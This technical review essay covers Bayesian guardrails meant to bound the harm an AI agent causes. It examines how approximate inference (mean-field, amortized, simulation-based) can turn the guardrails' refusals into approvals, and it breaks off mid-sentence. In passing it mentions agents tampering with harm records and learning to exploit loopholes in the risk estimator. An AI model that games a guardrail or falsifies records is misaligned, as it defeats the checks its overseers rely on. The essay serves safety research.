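The worst-case rule comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that collects its most probable models of the world until their combined posterior probability reaches a fixed threshold β. The agent then follows the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. It lets a trusted mentor choose instead if the mentor might do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

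Their main safety theorem covers events that have never happened, including catastrophes nobody has thought to describe. For any such event within a given limit of computational complexity, setting β close enough to 1 makes the probability that the agent will be the first to cause it as small as desired. The proof uses a hypothetical model that matches the true model until the event occurs and then gives no reward ever again. Until then, it fits the data exactly as well as the true model, so its posterior probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. While this hypothetical model is in the set, every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

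Suppose the true model has a posterior probability of 0.5 and the copy has a thousandth of that, 0.0005. The copy is certain to be in the set only if β is above 0.9995. The agent's caution then depends on a very improbable model that no evidence favours over the true one. An approximate posterior could drop the copy and still predict every observation just as well.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced the cut-off α and proved the result that Bengio and colleagues adapted as Proposition 4.4 (the truth stays in the set). Their system imitates a human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

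In a toy example from Cohen and colleagues, an imitator with about half a million candidate models helps a travel agent choose restaurants for fussy clients. Over 20 runs with α set to 10⁻¹⁴, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or in roughly 4% of the cases that called for a recommendation, and no client left. But choosing α requires an estimate of the prior on the true model, and they say they cannot offer general guidance on that. Setting α too low also loosens their limit on how much the imitator asks for help, because that limit grows with 1/α³.

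*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) continues this line of work with an agent that returns control to a mentor when a plan looks risky under its Bayesian uncertainty. The paper proves a similar guarantee about simple events that the mentor has not yet caused, and leaves computable approximations to future work.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tampering with records. Suppose one theory predicts when harm will occur and another predicts when the records will show harm. Until the recording system fails, both fit the data equally well, so the ratio between their posteriors stays constant. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the set. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt. It may not be able to refuse later attempts if the first succeeds, because the false records then count as evidence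 against the true theory.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on their gambling problem with 1,024 candidate strings, few enough to compute exact posteriors. An agent chooses among ten arms, each with a visible string of ten binary digits. One of the candidates, hidden from the agent, determines the rewards. An arm gives one point for every position where its string and the hidden one both have a 1, plus random noise that averages zero. Each reward is therefore evidence about all the arms. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all the candidates and tends to choose arms with a high expected reward.

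If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. Without an explosion, an episode ends after 25 choices or when the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and included a guardrail that uses the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have.

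| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero for small C, many at C = 0.1 | Usually higher than with averaging at larger C |
| Averaging | Zero for small C, many at larger C | Usually lower than with cheating at larger C |
| Product | Few | Low |
| Worst case, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low |
| Worst case, middling α | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Worst case, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early deaths reduce it at C = 0.1 |

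Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent dies in many episodes at C = 0.1, because the threshold applies to each choice separately. If every choice carried a 10% risk, the agent would die in about 93% of full-length episodes. The product rule was very cautious even though the test broke two of its conditions: the data were not independent, and different hidden strings could produce identical rewards.

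None of the rules was best overall. The worst-case rule was safe with a small α mainly because it rejected almost everything, and with an intermediate α it had no consistent advantage over plain averaging. Bengio and colleagues list how to prevent excessive caution as an open problem and suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

They also checked how often the worst-case estimate was high enough. An agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions. At larger values of α, the estimate exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. When an action really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

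The posterior in this test was exact, so approximation cannot explain the underestimates. The cut-off caused them by discarding the theories that predicted harm, and at α = 1 the guardrail relies on a single best guess. These results do not contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001 because the prior on the true string is 1/1,024.

### A sharper posterior silences all three rules

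In the hospital example, all three rules refused the update. Suppose the guardrail instead uses an overconfident approximation that squares each posterior probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the theories had equal priors, counting every observation twice would give the same result.

| | Exact posterior | Squared posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, conflict, fault | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.992, 0.008, 0.0005 |
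| Averaging rule | 0.031, refuses | 0.011, allows |
| Product rule | 0.90, refuses | 0.01, allows |
| Worst-case rule, α = 0.01 | 0.90, refuses | 0.01, allows |

All three rules now allow the update. The theories are ranked as before, and only about 9% of the probability has moved. But the average risk has fallen to a third of its former value, and the other two rules' estimates have fallen by a factor of ninety, because those rules now use the routine theory instead of the fault theory.

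The conflict theory only just misses the cut-off. Lowering α to 0.005 would keep it in the set, and its harm probability of 0.05 is enough for a refusal. Keeping the fault theory as well would require an α just below 0.0005.

Dropping only the fault theory also makes the averaging and product rules allow the update, even though this moves just 2% of the probability. The worst-case rule still refuses the update, but only because the conflict theory happens to predict a risk above the threshold.

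Refusal depends on small probabilities in the tail of the belief, unlike deference, which depended on the belief's overall spread. An approximation can therefore match the exact posterior on 98% of the probability mass and still turn a refusal into an approval.

### Approximating the plausible set

The theorems assume an exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues remark that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. With random sampling, for example, a theory with a posterior of 0.00005 turns up about once in 20,000 samples, so a guardrail that draws 1,000 samples misses it about 95% of the time. Missing it changes the posterior-weighted average probability of harm by at most 0.00005, but it can change the worst-case estimate from near-certain harm to almost none.

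The guardrail also has to search for a cautious theory each time the agent proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues suggest using trained samplers for this search. They list the effect of approximation error as another open problem, and ask how to correct for it conservatively and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

Bengio stresses in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the approach needs unlimited computing power only in the limit, and does not need unlimited data. This is true of the worst-case rule, whose guarantee applies from the first observation, but the product rule also needs enough data for the true theory to become the most probable.

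Tests with language-model agents suggest that adding a prediction of harm does not by itself make an agent safe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined guardrails that use a model's predictions of what an action will lead to. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Constraining the agent with them sometimes provided useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. It also required much more computation and could reduce the number of tasks the agent completed.

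### Comparing action with abstention

Bengio and colleagues (2026) define a newer guardrail for Scientist AI, which measures how much an output would add to the risk. The predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event twice, once supposing that the system releases the output and once supposing that it abstains. The guardrail converts both estimates to log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log[p / (1 − p)], and calculates

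added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld.

It counts a negative result as zero and withholds the output if the added risk reaches a threshold, called C′ here. The paper's symbol for this threshold is α, but it is a risk threshold like C and is unrelated to the plausibility cut-off.

Log-odds emphasize relative changes in probability. Raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, whereas raising it from 30% to 35% adds only 0.23. With C′ = 1, the guardrail blocks the first output and releases the second, although the second raises the probability of harm by more percentage points. A fixed limit of C = 0.02 on the total probability would release the first and block the second. The new rule suits a guardrail meant to limit only the change in risk caused by its own outputs.

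The rule uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, which approximates an average over theories, rather than searching for a worst case. A narrow posterior therefore affects it much as it affects the averaging rule. Suppose the hospital faces a harm probability of 0.005 without the update, whichever theory is true. The update adds 1.85 to the log-odds of harm under the exact posterior but only 0.77 under the squared posterior, so a guardrail with C′ = 1 that relies on the squared posterior allows the update. Bengio and colleagues intend the threshold to include a margin for such errors.

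The comparison also assumes that abstaining is the safe option. This is reasonable if withholding an answer has no consequences, but withholding a warning about a failing drug pump could do harm. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action to take when the guardrail refuses its proposal.

Even when each output adds little risk, the total may be large. If a hundred outputs each add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm and the effects accumulate, a one-in-a-million chance of harm grows to about 2%. The paper therefore sets a separate limit, A_safe, on how much risk the whole sequence of outputs adds compared with always abstaining. Keeping every output below C′ does not guarantee that the sequence stays below A_safe, even if the predictor computes the exact posterior.

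## How variational inference misstates uncertainty

Variational inference replaces the sum or integral in Bayes' rule with a search through a simpler family of distributions for the member q closest to the posterior p. This can be orders of magnitude faster than sampling. Its errors are regular enough for researchers to prove theorems about them.

"Closest" usually means the smallest KL(q ‖ p). That looks circular, because the formula contains the posterior that nobody can compute. Han and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*, give the standard way around this:

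KL(q ‖ p) = log P(D) − ELBO(q).

The evidence, P(D), is the denominator in Bayes' rule. It is unknown but the same for every q. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the average under q of log [prior × likelihood ÷ q], which a computer can estimate. The ELBO and KL(q ‖ p) sum to log P(D), so changing q to raise the ELBO lowers KL(q ‖ p) by the same amount.

In the pump example, the evidence was 0.80, and its logarithm is −0.223. If q puts all its weight on the theory that the pump is sound, the ELBO is log 0.72 = −0.329. The gap between them is 0.105, the same KL divergence as before. In a real problem the evidence is unknown, so we can use the ELBO to tell which of two candidates is closer to the posterior, but not how far the better one is from it.

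The most common family, mean-field, treats the parameters as independent. A Gaussian belief about a million parameters has a million variances and about 500 billion covariances, and mean-field inference represents only the variances. It usually gets the centre of the belief right. Han and Yang prove that, in a broad class of models with independent observations, the mean-field average estimates the parameters about as accurately as the best standard methods. But the mean-field belief is too narrow, and more so in models with hidden variables, such as which cluster each observation belongs to. Checking the accuracy of the estimates would not reveal that the belief is too narrow.

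### Two crates on one scale

Suppose someone has weighed two crates on the same unreliable scale. The exact posterior for their weights is Gaussian, with a variance of 1 tonne squared for each crate. The correlation is 0.9, because a scale that reads low for one crate probably reads low for the other.

A mean-field approximation has no correlation, so by symmetry it only has to choose one variance d for both crates. The part of KL(q ‖ p) that depends on d is

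d / (1 − 0.9²) − log d,

which is smallest at d = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. This is the variance that one crate's weight would have if someone knew the other's exactly.

The size and direction of the error depend on the question. The table divides the sum and the difference of the weights by √2 to put the quantities it compares on the same scale.

| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
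| Weight of either crate | 1 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the weights ÷ √2 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Difference of the weights ÷ √2 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

Suppose a crane lifts both crates on one hook, and their estimated total weight is 3 tonnes below the crane's limit. The exact posterior gives a 6% chance of overload, while the mean-field approximation gives less than one in a million. A second crane hangs the crates from opposite ends of a beam and tips if their weights differ by more than a tonne. If the crates' estimated weights are equal, the exact posterior gives a 2.5% chance of tipping, while the mean-field approximation gives 10%. A guardrail with a risk threshold C of 5% should refuse the first lift and allow the second, but with the mean-field approximation it allows the first and refuses the second.

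Collecting more data can make variational inference understate uncertainty more severely in the direction where it is already least accurate. *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella, 2023) studies models that combine an overall average with an adjustment for each group, such as each state in an opinion survey. Raising the average and lowering every adjustment by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so the exact posterior contains strong correlations. The paper measures the error by the smallest ratio of approximate to exact variance in any direction, which is 0.1 for the crates. For a simplified version of these models, it proves that this ratio falls to zero at least as fast as 1/n when the number of responses n grows and the number of groups stays fixed. With 50 groups, 5,000 responses and as much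 variation between groups as within them, the ratio is below 0.005.

### Three measures of uncertainty

Measuring closeness differently changes the error but can't remove it. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare three measures of a belief's uncertainty:

- the variance of each parameter;
- the precision of each parameter, which for a Gaussian is 1 divided by the variance it would have if all the other parameters were known;
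- the generalized variance, which is the determinant of the covariance matrix and reflects the total volume that the belief occupies.

Their impossibility theorem states that if the exact posterior has any correlations, a factorized approximation (one that treats the parameters as independent) can match at most one of these measures. In the crate example, knowing one crate's weight would reduce the variance of the other from 1 to 0.19. A factorized approximation gives each weight the same variance whether or not the other is known, so it can't match both numbers. Correlation also narrows the exact belief to a thin ellipse with a generalized variance of 0.19, but in a factorized approximation the generalized variance always equals the product of the individual variances.

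Margossian and colleagues also rank several divergences by how wide an approximation they produce. Besides the two KL divergences, they include the Rényi divergences, a family that lies between them, and score-based divergences, which compare the slopes of the two log-densities. Applied to the crates, their formulas give these results, from narrowest to widest:

| Divergence minimized | Variance of each weight (exact: 1) | Generalized variance (exact: 0.19) |
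|---|---|---|
| Score-based, averaged over q | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| Rényi, order 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| KL(p ‖ q) | 1 | 1 |
| Score-based, averaged over p | 1.81 | 3.3 |

Minimizing KL(q ‖ p) with a factorized Gaussian q gets only the posterior's precisions right. Ranking the divergences by the variances they estimate gives the same order for every correlated Gaussian posterior. With three or more parameters, the score-based divergences can produce variances of zero or infinity.

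Minimizing KL(p ‖ q) gives the correct variances but requires averages over the exact posterior. Margossian and colleagues obtained these averages from long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior as it runs longer. The ranking by variance failed for three of the five non-Gaussian posteriors they tested. A ranking by entropy, a measure of overall spread, held for all five.

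### Losing a whole explanation

The crates' posterior has a single peak. When a posterior has several peaks, mean-field inference may keep only one of them.

Suppose a boiler's pressure and temperature are either both normal, with probability 0.9, or both high, with probability 0.1. A mean-field q treats pressure and temperature as independent. If it gives each a 10% chance of being high, it also gives a 9% chance of high pressure with normal temperature, and another 9% of the reverse. Both combinations have zero probability under the exact posterior, so KL(q ‖ p) is infinite. The divergence is finite only if q puts all its probability on one state. It is log(1/0.9) = 0.105 for "both normal" and log(1/0.1) = 2.3 for "both high". Minimizing it therefore selects "both normal", and the estimated chance of a dangerous boiler falls from 10% to zero.

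Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove the same result for continuous posteriors made of two components that lie apart in at least two coordinates. If the components don't overlap at all, the best mean-field approximation lies entirely within one of them. If they overlap slightly, it gives one of them very little weight. Suppose two equally probable components have no internal correlations, and each has 99.9% of its probability in its own corner of the space. The paper's bound implies that the best approximation gives one corner a probability of at most 1.3%, although the exact value is about 50%. A better search algorithm would not help, because the optimum itself has this fault.

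The approximation does not always keep the more probable component. If p is a mixture that gives component P₀ the weight w, an approximation confined to P₀ has

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ P₀) − log w.

The first term measures how well a factorized distribution fits the component's shape, so a component with strong internal correlations is less likely to be selected. If the best fit to P₀ has a KL divergence 2 units higher than the best fit to the other component, the search drops P₀ unless P₀'s weight exceeds 88%.

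Richer families reduce the problem but don't always solve it. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, found that training can lose peaks even when the family could represent all of them. One cause they identify is that the weight of a component in q can shrink to zero. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) proves that starting with a flattened version of the posterior and following a suitable schedule prevents such losses in a simple mixture model.

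For a rule that refuses risky actions, an approximation that drops an explanation is usually worse than one that modestly understates the spread. Suppose an approximation makes the standard deviation of the crates' total weight 10% too small. The estimated chance of overload falls from 6.2% to 4.4%, and lowering the risk threshold C from 5% to 4% would restore the refusal. But if an approximation drops the theory that the pump is cracked, the estimated risk falls to 1%, the same as for a sound pump. A threshold low enough to stop the cracked pump would then stop every sound pump too. Lowering the plausibility cut-off α doesn't help either, because the approximation gives the missing theory no probability.

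### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that mean-field inference can make predictions too uncertain, although textbooks usually describe it as overconfident. This can happen because the method's belief about the model's parameters is too narrow. The paper studies Bayesian linear regression, which models an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs plus noise, with a known noise level and the same prior variance for every weight.

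Suppose such a model predicts a patient's blood pressure from the doses of two drugs, each measured relative to its average. In the training data, doctors always raised or lowered both doses together, so the data show the drugs' combined effect but not the effect of each alone. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data reduce it to 0.053 for changes of both doses in the same direction. If one dose goes up and the other goes down, the exact variance stays at 1, because no patient in the data had such a change.

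The mean-field variance of each weight is the harmonic mean of the exact variances in these two directions, 2 / (1/0.053 + 1/1) = 0.1. The table compares input changes of the same overall size. Its last column gives the results for 1,024 inputs that always moved together in the training data.

| Change in the inputs | Exact variance | Mean-field, 2 inputs | Mean-field, 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
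| All together, as in the data | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Half up and half down | 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Odgers and colleagues prove that the main features of this example hold for any training data in their setting:

- If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the average mean-field variance is at most the exact one. This is the usual overconfidence.
- Along the direction in which the training inputs vary most, the mean-field variance is at least the exact one.
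- Averaged over the training inputs themselves, the mean-field variance is also at least the exact one. This is their main theorem.

In this setting, neither kind of error can occur without the other. The ratio of mean-field to exact variance always averages 1 across the principal directions of the exact posterior. With two drugs, the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1. The average excess on the training inputs is also proportional to the total shortfall across all directions.

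This is a serious problem for a safety trigger that should fire on unfamiliar cases. In the drug example, the exact variance is 19 times as large for the unfamiliar change as for the familiar one, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The mean-field variance is the same for both, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold below that variance sends every patient of this kind to a doctor, and a threshold above it sends none. A designer who wants few false alarms on familiar patients will choose the higher threshold and never learn from those patients that the trigger does not work. The trigger fails completely here because the data vary equally along every input. If the doctors had varied only one dose, the exact posterior would have no correlations and mean-field inference would be exact.

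Adjusting the overall width doesn't fix this. Practitioners often sharpen an approximate posterior because sharpening improves predictions, which is called the cold posterior effect. Odgers and colleagues explain part of the effect as a correction for excess uncertainty on familiar inputs. In the two-drug example, multiplying the mean-field variance by 0.53 makes it correct for familiar changes. But it also lowers the variance for unfamiliar changes from 0.10 to 0.053, when the correct value is 1.

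Simulations with 10,000 repetitions tested the linear theory. With two inputs, sharpening the posterior improved predictions for familiar inputs, and widening it improved predictions for unfamiliar ones. With 1,024 inputs, the mean-field predictions for familiar inputs were almost the same as they would have been with no data. For unfamiliar inputs, they were already close to the exact predictions, because the data had not changed the exact posterior's predictions there either.

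They then fitted curves built from bell-shaped functions. With 16 functions, the mean-field approximation matched the exact posterior well, but with 1,024 it was far too uncertain near the data. On real regression datasets, they used 500 functions and held out data from one end of a chosen input's range to serve as unfamiliar data. They repeated this with 15 random splits and compared the predictions using several measures of distance. On familiar test data, a posterior sharper than the standard mean-field one always worked best. The posterior that worked best on unfamiliar data was wider than the best one for familiar data, and often wider than the standard one.

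### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The exact posterior cannot be computed, but researchers can check approximations on small networks against two references. One is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges to the exact posterior. The other is a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network and allows exact calculation.

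A good model should be less certain between two clusters of data than at the clusters. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on how much less certain a mean-field network with one hidden layer of standard (ReLU) units can be. Along certain lines, including any line through the origin, the variance at a point between two others is at most the sum of their variances, provided the point is closer to the origin than both. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each cluster, it can't exceed about 0.14 at such a point, however far apart the clusters are. Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units, has an even tighter limit.

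Networks with two or more hidden layers can in principle represent almost any pattern of uncertainty, but training did not find the right one. Foong and colleagues measured the uncertainty at 300 points along a line through two clusters of data. Between the clusters, both approximations often gave a standard deviation about ten times too small, and at the clusters it was somewhat too large. Adding layers did not help. Even when the researchers started training from an approximation with the right uncertainty between the clusters, maximizing the ELBO removed that uncertainty. They also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks with one and two hidden layers, and its results closely matched the Gaussian process, so the error came from the approximation rather than the model.

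The same paper tested whether this uncertainty was useful for deciding what to ask. It used active learning, in which a model requests labels for the cases it is least sure about, much as an assistant might ask its user about them. The naval propulsion data had 14 inputs. Each model started with five labelled examples and requested 50 more. The table shows the final test error, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

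| Model | Error when it chose the examples | Error with random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field network, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field network, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The shallow mean-field network did much worse when it chose its own examples than when they were chosen at random. It selected too many examples far from the centre of the data and none from many clusters, including all those nearest the centre. A system like this may defer to people often and still fail to do so in the cases where it needs help.

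Standard tests can miss the problem. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by Foong and colleagues, found that mean-field networks did well on a common set of regression benchmarks but could "fail catastrophically" when the test data lay between clusters of training data. *Liberty or Depth* (2020), by Farquhar, Smith and Gal, gives a more optimistic picture of deep networks. In its experiments, adding layers increased the uncertainty between clusters, though not necessarily to the level that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would give.

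In these results, as in the linear theory, the approximation is too uncertain near the data and too confident elsewhere. But the theory doesn't explain the results in the gap between clusters. In a linear model, even the exact uncertainty is lowest near the centre of the data, so a point between two clusters doesn't count as unfamiliar.

It is also unclear which errors dominate in large networks. In the linear model with 1,024 inputs, overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs almost disappeared, and the main error was too much uncertainty on familiar ones. Odgers and colleagues report a preliminary sign of the same effect in neural networks. They trained two networks on a simple wave, and the one with 512 units per layer was much less certain near the data than the one with 16. But they had no exact posterior for comparison, and networks trained on a one-dimensional curve are very different from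 those a guardrail would use.

Few studies compare approximate methods with long sampling runs on modern networks, because those runs take so much computation. The best known is *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), by Izmailov and colleagues, which used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. It found that deep ensembles, which train several ordinary networks separately and average their predictions, came closer to the reference than standard variational inference did. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that large ensembles of ordinary networks matched or outperformed ensembles of Bayesian ones on familiar data. That result doesn't show which kind of ensemble is better at recognizing unfamiliar cases.

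Izmailov and colleagues also found that networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives a more accurate posterior, were good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but made surprisingly poor predictions when the data shifted away from the training conditions. A more accurate posterior could therefore help a system that hands unfamiliar cases to a person, yet give a guardrail worse estimates of harm in those same cases.

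## How amortized inference misstates uncertainty

Variational inference runs a new search for every posterior, which may take too long for a guardrail that has to evaluate a stream of proposed actions. Amortized inference does this work in advance by training a network on many example inputs. The trained network then turns any new input into an approximate posterior in one fast pass. Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest this as a plausible way to make the posteriors in their guardrail feasible to compute.

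Amortized inference is faster than an ordinary search but can be less accurate, because the search fits q to one dataset, whereas the amortized network uses the same weights for all of them. The amortization gap is the extra error this causes for a given input, measured as how much further the network's answer is from the exact posterior than the best member of the same family would be.

### One network for every input

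Suppose a network estimates the weights of crates from scale readings. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1 tonne for the nine in ten scales that are good and 3 tonnes for the rest, which are worn. The network always gets the posterior mean right but is too small to tell good scales from worn ones, so it gives every crate the same variance. If training minimizes the average of KL(p ‖ q), the best single variance is the average of the exact variances, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the standard deviation is about 1.34 tonnes.

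| Scale | Exact standard deviation | Network's standard deviation | Coverage of its 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (90% of crates) | 1 | 1.34 | 99% |
| Worn (10% of crates) | 3 | 1.34 | 62% |
| All crates | | | 95% |

The exact posteriors are bell-shaped, and so is q, so a separate search for each crate would have found them. All of the error is therefore amortization gap. Overall coverage is almost perfect, yet the ranges for worn scales miss the true weight 38% of the time. A real network would probably learn to recognize a worn scale, but rare kinds of input contribute little to the training loss, so training does less to reduce the network's errors on them.

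In *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026) bound the error of a sampler that draws some parameters from trained networks and updates the rest by conventional methods. The bound depends on how accurate the networks are for the observed data. But training minimizes the average error over simulated data, which can be small even if the error for the observed data is large.

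They also prove that the networks can be almost perfect on average over the exact posterior while the sampler spends nearly all its time at values that are rare under that posterior. This happens if a network is wrong only at certain rare values, but its errors make the sampler unlikely to leave them.

Their experiments gave much better results than this worst case. One model, with 21,757 parameters, described the mathematics scores of 256,416 students in 54 countries. Its structure made it possible to use a conventional sampler as a reference. Stevenson and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two samplers' draws apart, where 50% accuracy is chance. Its accuracy was 50.8% on the population-level parameters but 76.4% on all the parameters together. The medians for individual schools and countries agreed closely, so the remaining difference must come from something the medians don't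 capture, such as how the parameters vary together.

### Why a loss that favours broad answers can give narrow ones

Neural posterior estimation is the standard form of amortized inference for scientists who have a simulator but no formula for the likelihood. They draw parameters θ from the prior, run the simulator to get data x, and repeat this many times. A network then learns a distribution q(θ | x) by minimizing the average of

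−log q(θ | x)

over the simulated pairs. With unlimited pairs, this average equals the average of KL(p ‖ q) plus a constant. That is the opposite direction from standard variational inference, so one might expect the errors to be on the broad side.

With a limited number of pairs, training can make q too narrow instead. Each simulated dataset usually comes with a single value of θ, so the network can lower its loss by putting a narrow peak on that value. Every time the peak's width halves, the loss on that pair falls by log 2, or about 0.69, and it can keep falling without limit. On new pairs, however, if the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1 and q has the right centre, narrowing q's standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 raises the expected loss by 0.81. Researchers can limit this overfitting by stopping when the loss on held-out pairs begins to rise, but q may still be too narrow.

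The posterior from a single network also leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights. Many different networks would fit 1,000 training simulations about equally well but give different posteriors.

Sequential training adds a feedback loop. To save simulations, sequential methods train a first network, use its posterior for the observed data to decide which parameters to simulate next, and train again. Suppose the exact posterior gives some region 10% probability, but the first network gives it 0.1%. Of the next 1,000 simulations, about one will come from that region instead of 100, so the second network gets almost no data that could correct the error.

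### Coverage on seven simulators

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, carried out the first large test of whether such methods are overconfident. They compared seven algorithms:

- Neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation are amortized. The second trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones, and calculates the posterior from its output.
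- Three neural methods train sequentially, one each for the posterior, the likelihood and the ratio.
- Two versions of approximate Bayesian computation use no network. They keep the parameters whose simulated data resemble the observed data.

The seven simulators covered an artificial test problem, particle collisions, the spread of an infection, a queue, predators and prey, a stream of stars disturbed by dark matter, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. Each test had at most three unknown parameters, and the budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

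Measuring expected coverage doesn't require the exact posterior. The researchers drew parameters from the prior, simulated data from them, and ran the algorithm on the data to get an approximate posterior. They then found the smallest region containing, say, 95% of that posterior and checked whether it included the true parameters. The expected coverage is the share of many repetitions in which it did. For the amortized methods, they used at least 5,000 new pairs of parameters and data and trained five networks at each budget. For the other methods, they had to repeat the whole inference procedure for each of 300 datasets. An average evaluation on the common benchmarks took about 200 days of processor time for an amortized method and 2,800 for a non-amortized one.

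Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one simulator. The problem tended to be worse with small simulation budgets and with the methods that weren't amortized, even though their designers meant them for small budgets. Larger budgets often helped, but even the largest did not guarantee wide enough regions. Hermans and colleagues suggest the feedback loop as one explanation for the sequential methods' overconfidence. Averaging several separately trained networks raised coverage, though not always enough.

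These results may make amortization look safer than it is. The amortized methods were less overconfident on average over datasets drawn from the prior, but the crate example shows that coverage can be good on average and still poor for one kind of input. High coverage also doesn't show that a method is useful, because a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect expected coverage.

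Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence. They compare an approximation that is too narrow with one that is too wide. The two are equally good when judged by how well a classifier can tell them from the exact posterior, but the narrow one excludes values that may be true, which can send research in the wrong direction. The wide one only fails to exclude false values. Hermans and colleagues conclude that an approximation should err on the wide side however much computation is available.

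In the doctoral thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) argues that an approximate calculation can lead a scientist to reject a correct theory that an exact calculation would have kept. Delaunoy therefore treats approximation as a further source of uncertainty that the answer should include, much like the "computational uncertainty" of Bengio and colleagues (2025). The thesis also develops training methods that make narrow answers less likely.

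Excessively wide uncertainty estimates are a more serious problem for a guardrail than they are in this argument. In the exploding-bandit experiment, the most cautious guardrails prevented deaths by rejecting almost everything.

### True values far from the training data

Hermans and colleagues assumed that each simulator described the real data correctly. In *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the training examples differ from the cases of interest. They used newer estimators, including normalizing flows, which reshape a simple distribution through reversible steps, and flow matching, which learns to move random noise towards plausible parameter values.

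In an example with one parameter, the flow's 90% regions contained the truth far less than 90% of the time over a wide range of true values. In another with two parameters, the 95% regions from flow matching contained the truth far less than 95% of the time when it lay away from the centre of the training values. The worst result came from real observations of stars, where an estimator trained on a biased selection produced 90% regions that had almost no chance of containing the true values in large parts of the parameter space.

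A better approximation would not have prevented all of this. Suppose the prior for a quantity is a standard Gaussian, and one measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The exact 95% range contains the truth 95% of the time on average over the prior. But it does so 99% of the time when the true value is 0 and only 41% of the time when it is 3, because the prior shifts the range towards values that are more probable under it. Carzon and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly estimated posteriors have the same problem. Their results therefore combine approximation error with the effect of an unsuitable prior, and only the approximation error would shrink with a better network or more simulations of the same kind.

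### Sampling theories in proportion to their probability

The estimators described so far return distributions over a few numbers. But a theory about the world may be a causal graph or a program, and there are too many possible theories to list. Bengio and colleagues (2024) suggest generative flow networks (GFlowNets) as one way to sample such theories.

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step. To build a causal graph, for example, it can start with no arrows and add one at a time. Training aims to make it produce each finished object with probability proportional to a positive score, called the reward. If the reward of a theory τ is

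R(τ) = P(τ) · P(D | τ),

the prior times the likelihood, then the GFlowNet's target is the posterior. This is attractive because the reward of any one theory may be easy to calculate even when the evidence P(D) is not.

Malkin, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced a widely used training loss. For a path s that ends in theory τ, the loss is

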